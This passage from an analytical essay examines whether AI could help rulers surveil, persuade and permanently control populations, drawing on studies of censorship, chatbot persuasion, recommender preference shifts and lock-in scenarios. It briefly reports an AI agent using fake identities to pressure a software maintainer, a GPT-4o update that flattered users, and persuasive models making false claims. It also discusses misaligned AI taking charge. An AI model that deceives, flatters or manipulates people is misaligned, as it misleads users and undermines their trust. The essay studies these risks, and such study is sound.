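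The programme still seems to have frightened people. In October 2025, three unions sued over the social media monitoring. One was the United Auto Workers, which represents many graduate students. It said that over 60% of the surveyed members who knew of the programme had changed what they did online. The union had an interest in a high figure, and the members who answered may have been the most worried. Even so, citizens joined some of the largest demonstrations in American history that year. Monitoring deters people most when an official can easily take away something they depend on, such as permission to stay in the country.

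### What frightened people hide

Frightened people also tell their rulers less. Deleting a complaint removes information about what went wrong, and arresting the person who made it discourages others from complaining. King and colleagues think the Chinese government once tolerated criticism partly because angry posts about a corrupt mayor helped the central government find and replace him. A government that used language models to delete every complaint would lose this source of information.

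An AI system learns to recognise dissent from examples, but censorship and fear remove those examples. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang calls this problem the digital dictator's dilemma. Yang trained models on Chinese data and found that they were worse at censoring when more censorship and repression had come before. Their accuracy fell most during crises, when people suddenly said what they thought. More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from countries with free speech helped.

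Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can mislead autocrats. Democratic leaders learn from elections, newspapers and courts when a policy is failing, while autocrats have few such sources and may hope that AI can replace them. But if officials have falsified the statistics and citizens have hidden their views, an AI system trained on the resulting data will report that all is well, and the ruler will find the answer harder to question because it seems objective.

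Better AI could solve part of this problem. Today's language models are trained on text from all over the world, including free countries, so they can recognise a complaint that Chinese censors have never seen. People's purchases, journeys and private messages also reveal things they would not say in public, and many people now confide in chatbots. Xu notes that rulers have an incentive to keep arrests quiet so that others keep speaking freely.

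Finding organisers among millions of people is difficult even with good data. Suppose a city of 10 million contains 1,000 people who would start a protest. A system that identified 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct names and about 100,000 wrong ones. Arresting them all would create far more opponents than it removed. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.01%, it would produce about 1,000 wrong names, and nearly half of the people on the list would be real organisers. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a moderately accurate system is of little use for arrests, while a very accurate one could be a serious threat. AI agents might reach that accuracy by reading the messages of all 100,000 suspects, which no police force has the staff to do.

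I think better AI would help rulers more with finding organisers than with understanding the public. The police need evidence about what one person is doing to find an organiser. But to know how much hardship the public will accept, a ruler has to predict how millions of people would react to a situation that has not yet arisen, and those people may not know themselves. A government could therefore prevent most small protests while becoming worse at avoiding the policies that cause large ones.

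### Protests that went ahead

A list of successful protests makes surveillance look weaker than it is, because the protests it prevented leave few traces. Several recent cases still show its limits. In November 2022, after a fire killed ten people in the locked-down city of Urumqi, crowds in many Chinese cities protested against the government's Covid restrictions. Some held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to search for. Within two weeks the government dropped most of the restrictions. The protests were probably only part of the reason, since the virus was already spreading out of control and the lockdowns were hurting the economy. Police later used phone location data to trace participants and detained some of them.

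Years of lockdowns had lowered millions of people's thresholds for protesting, and the fire gave them a common occasion to act. Too many people moved early for the authorities to stop them. Something similar happened in Bangladesh in 2024. Sheikh Hasina's government had spent heavily on equipment to intercept calls and messages, and it shut down the internet when students protested against a quota for government jobs. Security forces killed hundreds of people, which brought out larger crowds, and Hasina fled in August after the army declined to keep shooting.

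Hungary provided a more direct test of facial recognition. In March 2025 its parliament allowed the police to ban the Budapest Pride march and to use the technology to identify anyone who went anyway, with fines of up to about €500. The march in June drew at least 100,000 people by most estimates, far more than in earlier years, and the police announced the following month that they would not pursue the participants. Their numbers helped protect them, because fining 100,000 people takes a lot of work and is politically awkward. Software could do that work, and if a government could fine 100,000 people as easily as 100, joining a large crowd would be no safer than joining a small one. People who now wait for others to go first might then never go.

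Iran had used cameras and a phone app to enforce its rules on women's dress, but surveillance did not prevent protests over the economy from spreading across the country in the last days of 2025. The government cut off the internet in January and ended the protests by killing at least 3,000 people, by its own count. Hasina's government had failed to end the protests it faced, but Iran's succeeded because its forces kept shooting.

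## Can AI systems change what people believe and want?

Iran's government ended the protests by force, which gave nobody a reason to support it. A ruler would be safer if people no longer wanted what the protesters had demanded. Changing what people want is preference shaping, Lukes's third dimension of power. AI might do this in three ways. AI systems can argue with people directly. A system built for another purpose, such as keeping people on a website, can gradually change their tastes. Whoever controls an AI model can also decide what it tells its users. Researchers have measured direct persuasion much better than the other two.

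### Conversations that change minds

In an early study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Many conspiracy theorists reject what their government says, so the AI reduced a kind of dissent. But it used largely accurate evidence on the points each person had raised, and most people would welcome that. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

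*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes AI persuasive. In the study, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. In each conversation, the model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position out of 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

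Tailoring messages to each person, which many people had worried about, added less than half a point. Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points. Developers' work after this initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in that later work were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also built a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would persuade best. Using it to choose replies raised a small model that anyone can download from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. So a group without much money could also build a persuasive model.

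The most persuasive models were often the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims were probably a by-product. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) that a model that needs a huge number of facts eventually runs out of good ones.

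People seem harder to persuade about candidates they already know well. Before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. It moved people who opposed its candidate by two to four points on a 100-point scale. Before elections in 2025, similar chatbots tested on 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles moved opponents by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, and that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and few of the Americans changed how they planned to vote.

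AI also persuades better than skilled people do, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, revised from a June preprint) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Members of the public moved people by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by 21 pence.

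AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it can write more. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while AI produced almost 300 words at once. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

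Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

Weakening an opposition may not require converting its members. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 could make people less sure of their political attitudes but not more sure. The social scientist Lisa Argyle similarly noted that the American voters felt warmer towards the other candidate without thinking worse of their own. In Kuran's threshold model, a slight loss of commitment among the first few protesters can prevent a protest.

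An AI system can also pressure someone without a good argument. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a piece of software. The maintainer refused, but one refusal is little evidence of how often such pressure would work. Invented supporters mislead people about what others think, and swarms of AI accounts inside a protest movement would do the same. Better evidence or reasoning does not protect against this kind of deception.

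### From an experiment to a country

An AI that moves the people it talks to by 10 points will not move a whole country by 10 points. Suppose it reaches 5% of the population and half of the effect lasts. Average opinion then shifts by 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. Half is generous given the follow-up survey, in which about 14% remained. The table shows how the result changes with wider reach and more lasting effects:

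| Situation | Effect per person | People reached | Share that lasts | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign | 10 points | 5% | 50% | 0.25 points |
| One campaign, with faster fading | 10 points | 5% | 14% | 0.07 points |
| An assistant that half the country uses | 10 points | 50% | 14% | 0.7 points |
| The same assistant, with repeated conversations | 10 points | 50% | 50% | 2.5 points |

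AI assistants that people use every day would mainly change how many people a persuader reaches. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that reach matters most, because widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content but is rarely that much more persuasive. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

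Daily use might also keep the effect from fading. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), one conversation with a chatbot made people less hostile to the other party, but the change did not last, and the researchers suspect that lasting change needs repeated conversations. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived to the next month, the total effect would level off at about 17 points just after each conversation and 7 just before the next. These figures are probably too high, because people would be less persuaded by arguments they had already heard.

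A political campaign has to pay to get people into a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, with this cost included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. This saving is useful but hardly gives campaigns a new kind of power. The owner of a popular assistant would not have to pay to start conversations, because people already open it for help with things like recipes or tax forms. They might stop using it, though, if it kept bringing up politics.

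Rival persuaders would cancel out part of the effect. If the opposition had an equally good AI that reached as many people, average opinion would hardly move. If the government's AI reached 5% of people and the opposition's reached 3%, the shift in the first row would fall from 0.25 points to 0.1. Rivals can also attack the persuader's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning before the conversation helped. In earlier research, labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, so people may need a reason to distrust the system beyond knowing that it is an AI.

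Competition protects people less if both sides depend on the same few suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind the best models could decide which positions those models will argue for. A tenants' group and a property developer might pay for the same model, and the supplier could let it argue well for only one of them.

### Changing people's tastes to keep them watching

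A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos that a website shows each user, can change what people want without arguing for anything. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, which records how much the user likes each feature of the content. Another list, xₜ, describes the item the user chooses. The engagement it produces is uₜ · xₜ, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. What the system shows now also affects the user's later preferences, uₜ₊₁.

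A short-sighted recommender maximises only today's engagement. One that maximises the sum over a longer period can gain by making the user's preferences easier to satisfy. Suppose a woman's engagement is 6 with reports on her city government and 5 with comedy clips. Watching the reports leaves her tastes unchanged, while a period of comedy raises her engagement with comedy to 9:

| What the system shows | First period | Second period | Total engagement | Total by her original tastes |
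|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports twice | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Comedy twice | 5 | 9 | 14 | 10 |

The short-sighted system shows her the reports both times. The long-run system shows comedy because it loses 1 point of engagement at first but gains 3 later. Over ten periods, the totals would be 60 for reports and 86 for comedy, so the gain from changing her tastes is much larger over a longer horizon. Nobody at the company wanted her to stop following what her city government does, but she has, and she may enjoy the comedy and never complain.

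Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to test how recommender systems change preferences. The recommender that aimed at long-run engagement drove the simulated users' preferences towards the same point. It did 35% worse on a measure of unwanted change than one that aimed only at immediate engagement, which also shifted preferences, though less. In 2022 the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful shifting happens in practice.

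Experiments on real feeds have since given mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent less time on the sites, but their political attitudes hardly changed. Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that seven weeks with the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, moved people's views to the right. Turning the algorithm off did not move users back. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed.

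The incentive to shift preferences does not necessarily make people less rebellious. If angry posts hold attention better than comedy, the same system would create more dissent. Training a chatbot on users' ratings can create a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. A flattering chatbot would agree with a government's critics as readily as with its supporters.

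### Assistants with opinions

People may be more open to influence when they are writing something of their own. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and favoured one answer. These people argued for that answer more often and leaned towards it in a survey afterwards, and most did not notice the assistant's bias. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later got similar results with more than 2,500 people, on issues including the death penalty. Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce its effect.

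This fits poorly with the evidence that warnings help against persuasive chatbots. One possible explanation is that people can treat a chatbot's claims as someone else's, whereas people who accept a suggested sentence have made the argument themselves. A company that offered biased suggestions in an ordinary email program would also not need to get people to sit through a political debate.

Even an answer to a factual question can influence people. Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which popular chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' opinions, although nobody had instructed the chatbots to persuade. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports on experiments in which 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats used versions of ChatGPT, some of them politically biased. One experiment covered issues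 that few people think about, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Members of both parties moved towards the bias of the version they had used, though people who knew more about AI moved less. The effects are likely to be largest on obscure issues, since most people have no firm opinion about them.

### Culture selected by machines

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could change culture as a whole, even if each system had little influence on its own. Until recently, a song, a joke or a political idea could spread only if people liked it enough to repeat it. People did not always choose well, but a custom that badly harmed its followers was less likely to survive. If AI systems write most texts, choose which ones people see and summarise them, ideas could spread because they suit those systems. Culture might also change too fast for people to learn which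 new ideas harm them.

Today, a residents' newsletter that opposes a new data centre needs an editor and some neighbours who will read it. If the neighbours let AI assistants pick their local news, the assistants also have to select the newsletter. The editor could ask an AI to rewrite it in a style that assistants favour, and after a few years most newsletters might sound alike and cover the topics that assistants tend to pick. Nobody would have banned anything, and the residents might not know what they had missed.

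Some evidence suggests that machines select differently from people. Walter Laurito and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. The models picked the machine-written description more often than human judges did. But a preference for a certain style does not imply a preference for obedience, and machine-selected culture could just as well favour protest songs. People also still choose much of what they read and listen to, and they sometimes turn against AI-made material once they recognise it. How far machine selection will change culture is conjecture.

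### Who decides what a model answers?

Governments and owners can deliberately influence a model's answers. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Jennifer Pan, who helped study the deleted posts, and Xu, who studied the police databases, asked Chinese and Western models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and their answers contained more errors. Censors have to find calls to protest before they can delete them, but they don't have to find or delete anything if a model's answers never mention the protest.

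A government can also influence foreign models, because developers train them on text from its newspapers and websites. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that commercial models described governments more favourably when people asked in the language of a country with a less free press. This can happen without the developers intending it. Someone who uses an American chatbot to avoid censorship might still get part of the official view.

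Democratic governments can influence what AI models say through the models they choose to buy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Officials decide what counts as neutral. The order doesn't restrict which models citizens may use, but a company that wants government contracts may find it easier to change its model for everyone than to maintain a separate version for the government.

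The owners of a chatbot can change its answers within hours. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. In July Grok praised Hitler after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and the company apologised. That month, users saw a new version look up Musk's posts before answering questions on controversial subjects. The New York Times later asked Grok the same political questions under successive sets of instructions and found that many of its answers had moved to the right.

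Users noticed most of these changes because they were crude. Nobody would easily notice if a model left out one good argument in ten. xAI responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's instructions, which helps, but a company can also build a bias into a model during training, where outsiders cannot read it. Outsiders can still look for bias by asking a model thousands of questions and comparing its answers with those of competing models. This works better when the models' owners differ in their politics.

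Censorship can work even when people have the means to get around it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave some of 1,800 university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing Chinese internet censorship. The tools alone had little effect, because the students did not use them to read politically sensitive news. Other students received the tools along with four months of encouragement to read foreign news, such as paid quizzes on stories that foreign newspapers had covered. These students kept reading foreign news after the encouragement ended, and some paid to renew their access.

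The students who read foreign news changed a good deal. They knew more about current events, trusted the government less, were more pessimistic about the economy and more often planned to leave China, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. The experiment gives unusually direct evidence of what people would have thought if power over them had been weaker, which Lukes could seldom observe. But the students passed on little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship could therefore survive even if many citizens gained access to the open internet.

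AI assistants could make people either less or more curious about sensitive news. Someone who gets a smooth answer that looks complete has less reason to check another source. But an assistant could also point people to news they would not have looked for, as the researchers did. A government that approves every assistant can prevent this, but a student who runs an uncensored model on her own laptop can still ask about sensitive news if she thinks of the question.

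### Is it manipulation or learning?

The Beijing students changed their minds because researchers paid them to read particular newspapers, but few people outside the Chinese government would call this manipulation. Many people would object, though, to a writing assistant that changes opinions without anyone noticing. A criterion for manipulation has to explain why people judge these two cases differently.

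One possibility is to compare what people want now with what they would have wanted without the system. Carroll and colleagues propose doing this by adding up a user's engagement with the items they chose, then subtracting the engagement that the same items would have produced under "safe" preferences. The simplest safe preferences are the user's original ones. In the example above, the woman's engagement with comedy was 5 and then 9, while her original tastes would have given 5 and 5, so her score is 4. But people's tastes also change naturally, which the researchers estimate by modeling how tastes would develop if the system recommended items at random. If her engagement with comedy would have risen to 6 anyway, her score falls to 3.

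An advantage of this criterion is that nobody has to decide which preferences are good. But because it compares people with how they would otherwise have turned out, it would give a high score to a student who read foreign newspapers instead of only censored news, and to a pupil with an inspiring teacher. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measure will penalise some harmless changes, because they mean it to flag changes for investigation. If it were used to define manipulation, it would protect whatever people already believe, including what an earlier ruler had taught them.

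The competing criterion is how people came to change their minds. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, Argyle describes a democratic ideal in which people change their views through the "unforced force of the better argument", a phrase associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. This requires reliable information about many positions. The conversations about conspiracy theories mostly meet this standard, and so does reading foreign newspapers alongside Chinese ones. The biased writing assistant fails it because its users did not know it was steering them.

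The persuasive chatbots are a harder case. They gave reasons, and participants could answer back. But they presented only one side, some of their claims were false, and 37 claims in 15 minutes leave little time to check any. A person who changes her mind in such a conversation has partly learned something and partly been swayed by the number of claims. In the Hyundai example, a condition for honest persuasion was that the person would keep her new view after learning how she had reached it. That condition doesn't help much here, because people who used the biased writing assistant kept their new views even after the researchers explained the bias, perhaps because they had since found reasons of their own.

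The two criteria differ most clearly when an AI talks a frightened population out of a false rumour. The first flags the change because it is large and would not have happened without the AI. By the second, nothing is wrong if the evidence is sound. The second seems better wherever people exchange reasons, but it hardly applies to the woman who came to prefer comedy, because nobody gave her an argument. For recommender systems, the first is more useful, provided that people treat a high score as a reason to look more closely.

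Researchers could test the difficult cases by having a second, equally skilled AI make the best case against the view someone had been persuaded to adopt, with more time for checking claims. If the person kept the new view, the change would look more like learning, while if they dropped it, that would suggest the first AI had persuaded them by speaking first or at greater length. The second AI would need an independent owner, and a government that licenses every model could refuse to allow one.

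## Could such an order become permanent?

A government that licensed every AI model could still lose power, as most dictatorships have, so opponents who cannot win now can hope to outlast it. But some writers think AI could remove what has brought dictatorships down, and so make lock-in possible.

### How dictatorships have ended

Dictators have had more to fear from their own officers and ministers than from the public or foreign armies. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

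Svolik's list omits economic failure because it works through the other causes. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, Indonesia's currency lost most of its value. Students occupied the parliament, rioters burned parts of Jakarta, and President Suharto resigned after his ministers and generals deserted him.

A dictatorship can outlast its dictator. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz (2016) looked at 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Even when a regime falls, another autocracy takes its place about half the time, according to Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Frantz (2014).

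### Succession and the view from abroad

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) nevertheless treated succession as the main weakness of totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own citizens after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. Communist parties stayed in power in both countries, so a count of fallen regimes would miss these changes, even though the new leaders gave up much of what the old ones had wanted.

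Caplan also thought that foreign examples weaken officials' faith in their own system. Soviet officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and many lost that faith. A regime could cut its future leaders off from such influences, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals. In extracts published on Econlib (2005), Caplan concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helps to solve the succession problem and any movement towards world government. In *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem* (2007), he argued that the economist Ludwig von Mises had seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution disciplines dictators.

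In the 2008 chapter, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. These are guesses, but the gap between them shows how much his estimate depended on competition between countries. He was not very worried himself. After reading the whole book on global catastrophes that included his chapter, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that only nuclear war concerned him.

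North Korea is a difficult case for this theory. The Kim family has handed power from father to son twice, kept it through a famine that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and ruled for decades next to a far richer country that speaks the same language. North Korea did fall behind, as Caplan would expect, but its nuclear weapons now make an invasion very dangerous. A single country can apparently stay totalitarian for almost eighty years without AI, although that is far from permanent.

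### Stored values and automated guards

In *Weak point in "most important century"* (Cold Takes, 2021), the writer Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak point in his argument that this century could shape the very distant future, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) works the idea out in much more detail. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers then set up an institution to pursue some set of values and gave it the means to defend itself, that institution could last for millions of years. The paper claims only that this is feasible, and says little about whether anyone would do it.

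The institution would first need a lasting record of what its founders wanted. Written rules preserve only part of this, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. The founders could answer an AI system's questions about thousands of difficult cases, and later officials could consult a copy of that system. Computers can also correct storage errors by comparing copies. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time and the majority of five about 0.001%. With copies on every continent, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

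However, AI systems that carry out the founders' wishes would have to keep learning, and learning might change their values. For important decisions, the institution could therefore restart an untouched copy of the original system. It could brief several such copies differently and see whether they agreed. It could also reset systems that do routine work and have less experienced copies check the more experienced ones.

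Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider having a separate AI system watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost very roughly $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, seven times the world's economic output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, the cost would fall to about 7% of that output, and a richer world could pay it more easily. Much less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle elsewhere in space.

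The table compares these measures with the causes of past collapses. Finnveden and colleagues do not list economic failure separately, but they discuss stagnation. They mostly assume a world order, so the last column covers whether a single country could use the same measures.

| Cause of collapse | What might remove it | Would it work in one country? |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | AI systems that do not age and keep the founders' values | Yes |
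| Coups and splits in the elite | Loyal AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials | Yes |
| Revolt | Automated surveillance and enforcement | Yes |
| Defeat or unwelcome examples from abroad | A world government, or one power that dominates the rest | No |
| Economic failure | Cheap AI labour, or a willingness to stagnate | Partly, since a stagnant country falls behind its rivals |

Given Svolik's figures, the row on coups and splits is probably the most important. Ending ageing alone would do much less to make such an order permanent. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing, though this does not measure how much successors change.

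Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that values could be stored and a dominant institution defended. They are less sure that developers can align AI systems and keep them aligned, and they say they cannot rule out every source of drift. If alignment failed, they expect that misaligned AI systems would end up in charge, which would not help the institution's human opponents either.

### From a temporary lead to lasting dominance

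Most of the world's powers may never agree to set up such an institution. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe how one country or company might instead come to dominate the others. They think AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years or less, and that even a small lead could become very large in that time.

They illustrate this with two economies on the same path, one a step ahead of the other. Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio. But if the growth rate itself rises, so that the follower's economy at time *t* has size e^(*t*²) and the leader's has size e^((*t*+1)²), the leader's economy is e^(2*t*+1) times as large as the follower's. That is about 20 times as large at *t* = 1 and 150 times as large at *t* = 2, although the follower is still only one step behind.

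A leader could also use its advantage to take things that others would need to catch up. It might buy up rare minerals and good sites for power stations, file patents on a huge scale or build solar farms on the high seas. Russia expanded enormously between the 1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and has kept much of the land it gained through several revolutions. Space offers far more, since Earth receives only roughly one part in two billion of the Sun's energy. Whoever built the first large industry in space could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone.

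The growth example is weak mainly because followers can copy the leader. If the second economy had halved its delay by *t* = 2, the leader would be only about 16 times as large, a smaller ratio than at *t* = 1. Britain's lead in steam power did not stop Germany and the United States from overtaking it in industry. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. A future leader might be more ruthless, or too far ahead for others to copy it in time, but the other powers would know this too and might act early.

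MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a peaceful route to a lasting order. Two rival states could agree on a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it, including on their own automated armies. This could prevent a war, but the treaty might remain in force even after both sides came to regret it.

### Beliefs that freeze without a ruler

A population might also get stuck with a belief that nobody imposed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that this could happen because language models learn from people who have learned from language models. A user tells a model what she thinks, the model's next version learns it, and she then takes that version's answer as independent confirmation of her view.

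In the mathematical version, *N* − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and sees the AI's estimate, which combines everyone's. The AI weights each person's stated confidence by λ₁, and people weight the AI's by λ₂, so confidence that passes from the people to the AI and back is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the multiplier is about 0.25, so the recirculated confidence fades and everyone approaches the truth. With both weights at 0.2, the multiplier is about 4. Confidence then grows exponentially while evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors soon outweigh anything people measure later.

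Qiu and colleagues call a multiplier above 1 a fairly weak condition, but they note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI simply averaged its users, λ₁ would be 1/(*N* − 1) and the multiplier would equal λ₂, so beliefs would freeze only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. AI systems that learn from sources other than people would also counteract the loop, as would fact-checking.

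The researchers also simulated 100 people with a small language model and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that could see all their opinions. On each of four controversial topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. This shows that the process can happen among copies of one model. But the simulated people never received new evidence, which might have changed their opinions.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. To measure diversity, they calculated how closely related the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the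 most active users individually, all six estimates also pointed to a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence for frozen beliefs. Something else may have changed when the models did, as the researchers acknowledge, and the models may not have been trained on these conversations. People who discuss the same few subjects can also disagree strongly about them. Even if the hypothesis is right, the loop does not inherently favor rulers, and a population could become just as attached to the false belief that its government is corrupt.

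### Can instructions last for centuries?

A ruler's instructions may survive perfectly and still become unclear. Since 1868 the American constitution has guaranteed everyone "the equal protection of the laws". The Supreme Court decided in 1896 that this allowed racial segregation, and in 1954 that it forbade segregation in public schools, although nobody had changed the wording. A stored AI adviser would preserve more of the ruler's thinking than a sentence does. But if it had to decide 500 years later whether a digital copy of a dead person could vote, it would need to learn much about the new world, and its answer might depend on who explained that world to it.

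Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious institution could choose a safe compromise, avoid troublesome questions, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. A world order might be able to do this, but a single country could not do so for long if its rivals kept developing better weapons. Ambiguity therefore threatens both, but is harder for a country to avoid.

Shared failures also threaten both. Error correction works well when copies fail independently, but a flaw in their common training could affect all of them at once. If the chance of a shared failure that ends the regime is 0.1% each year, the chance of at least one in a thousand years is about 63%. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need to reduce the yearly risk to about one in ten million. It might manage this by learning from smaller failures, but nobody has experience running any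 institution so reliably. A world order could be more exposed than a country in one respect, because a single cyberattack might reach everything. It would also have no free countries left whose data could help its AI systems understand what frightened citizens really think.

Competing powers mainly threaten an order limited to one country. They can invade it, shelter its exiles and show its citizens another way to live. A world order would have no such rivals, but someone would first have to create it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls it "a tall order" to win dominance and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change.

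A long-lived order can also change a great deal. The Catholic Church has kept its basic organisation for many centuries, yet in 1965 it endorsed a right to religious freedom that a pope had condemned in 1864. Finnveden and colleagues accept that an institution could block every source of change except a few it approves of, such as voting or moral reflection. This is true of countries as well as world orders. Since 1949, Germany's constitution has forbidden any amendment that would abolish democracy, and voters have replaced their government many times under it.

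## How plausible is the scenario as a whole?

Lasting rule by a few people or by AI would need several things to go wrong first. Taken together, the arguments about coups, automated economies and lock-in rest on four premises:

1. AI replaces people in most of the roles that give them leverage.
2. Control becomes concentrated in a few hands or passes out of human hands.
3. Opponents fail to act while they still have leverage.
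4. The result lasts.

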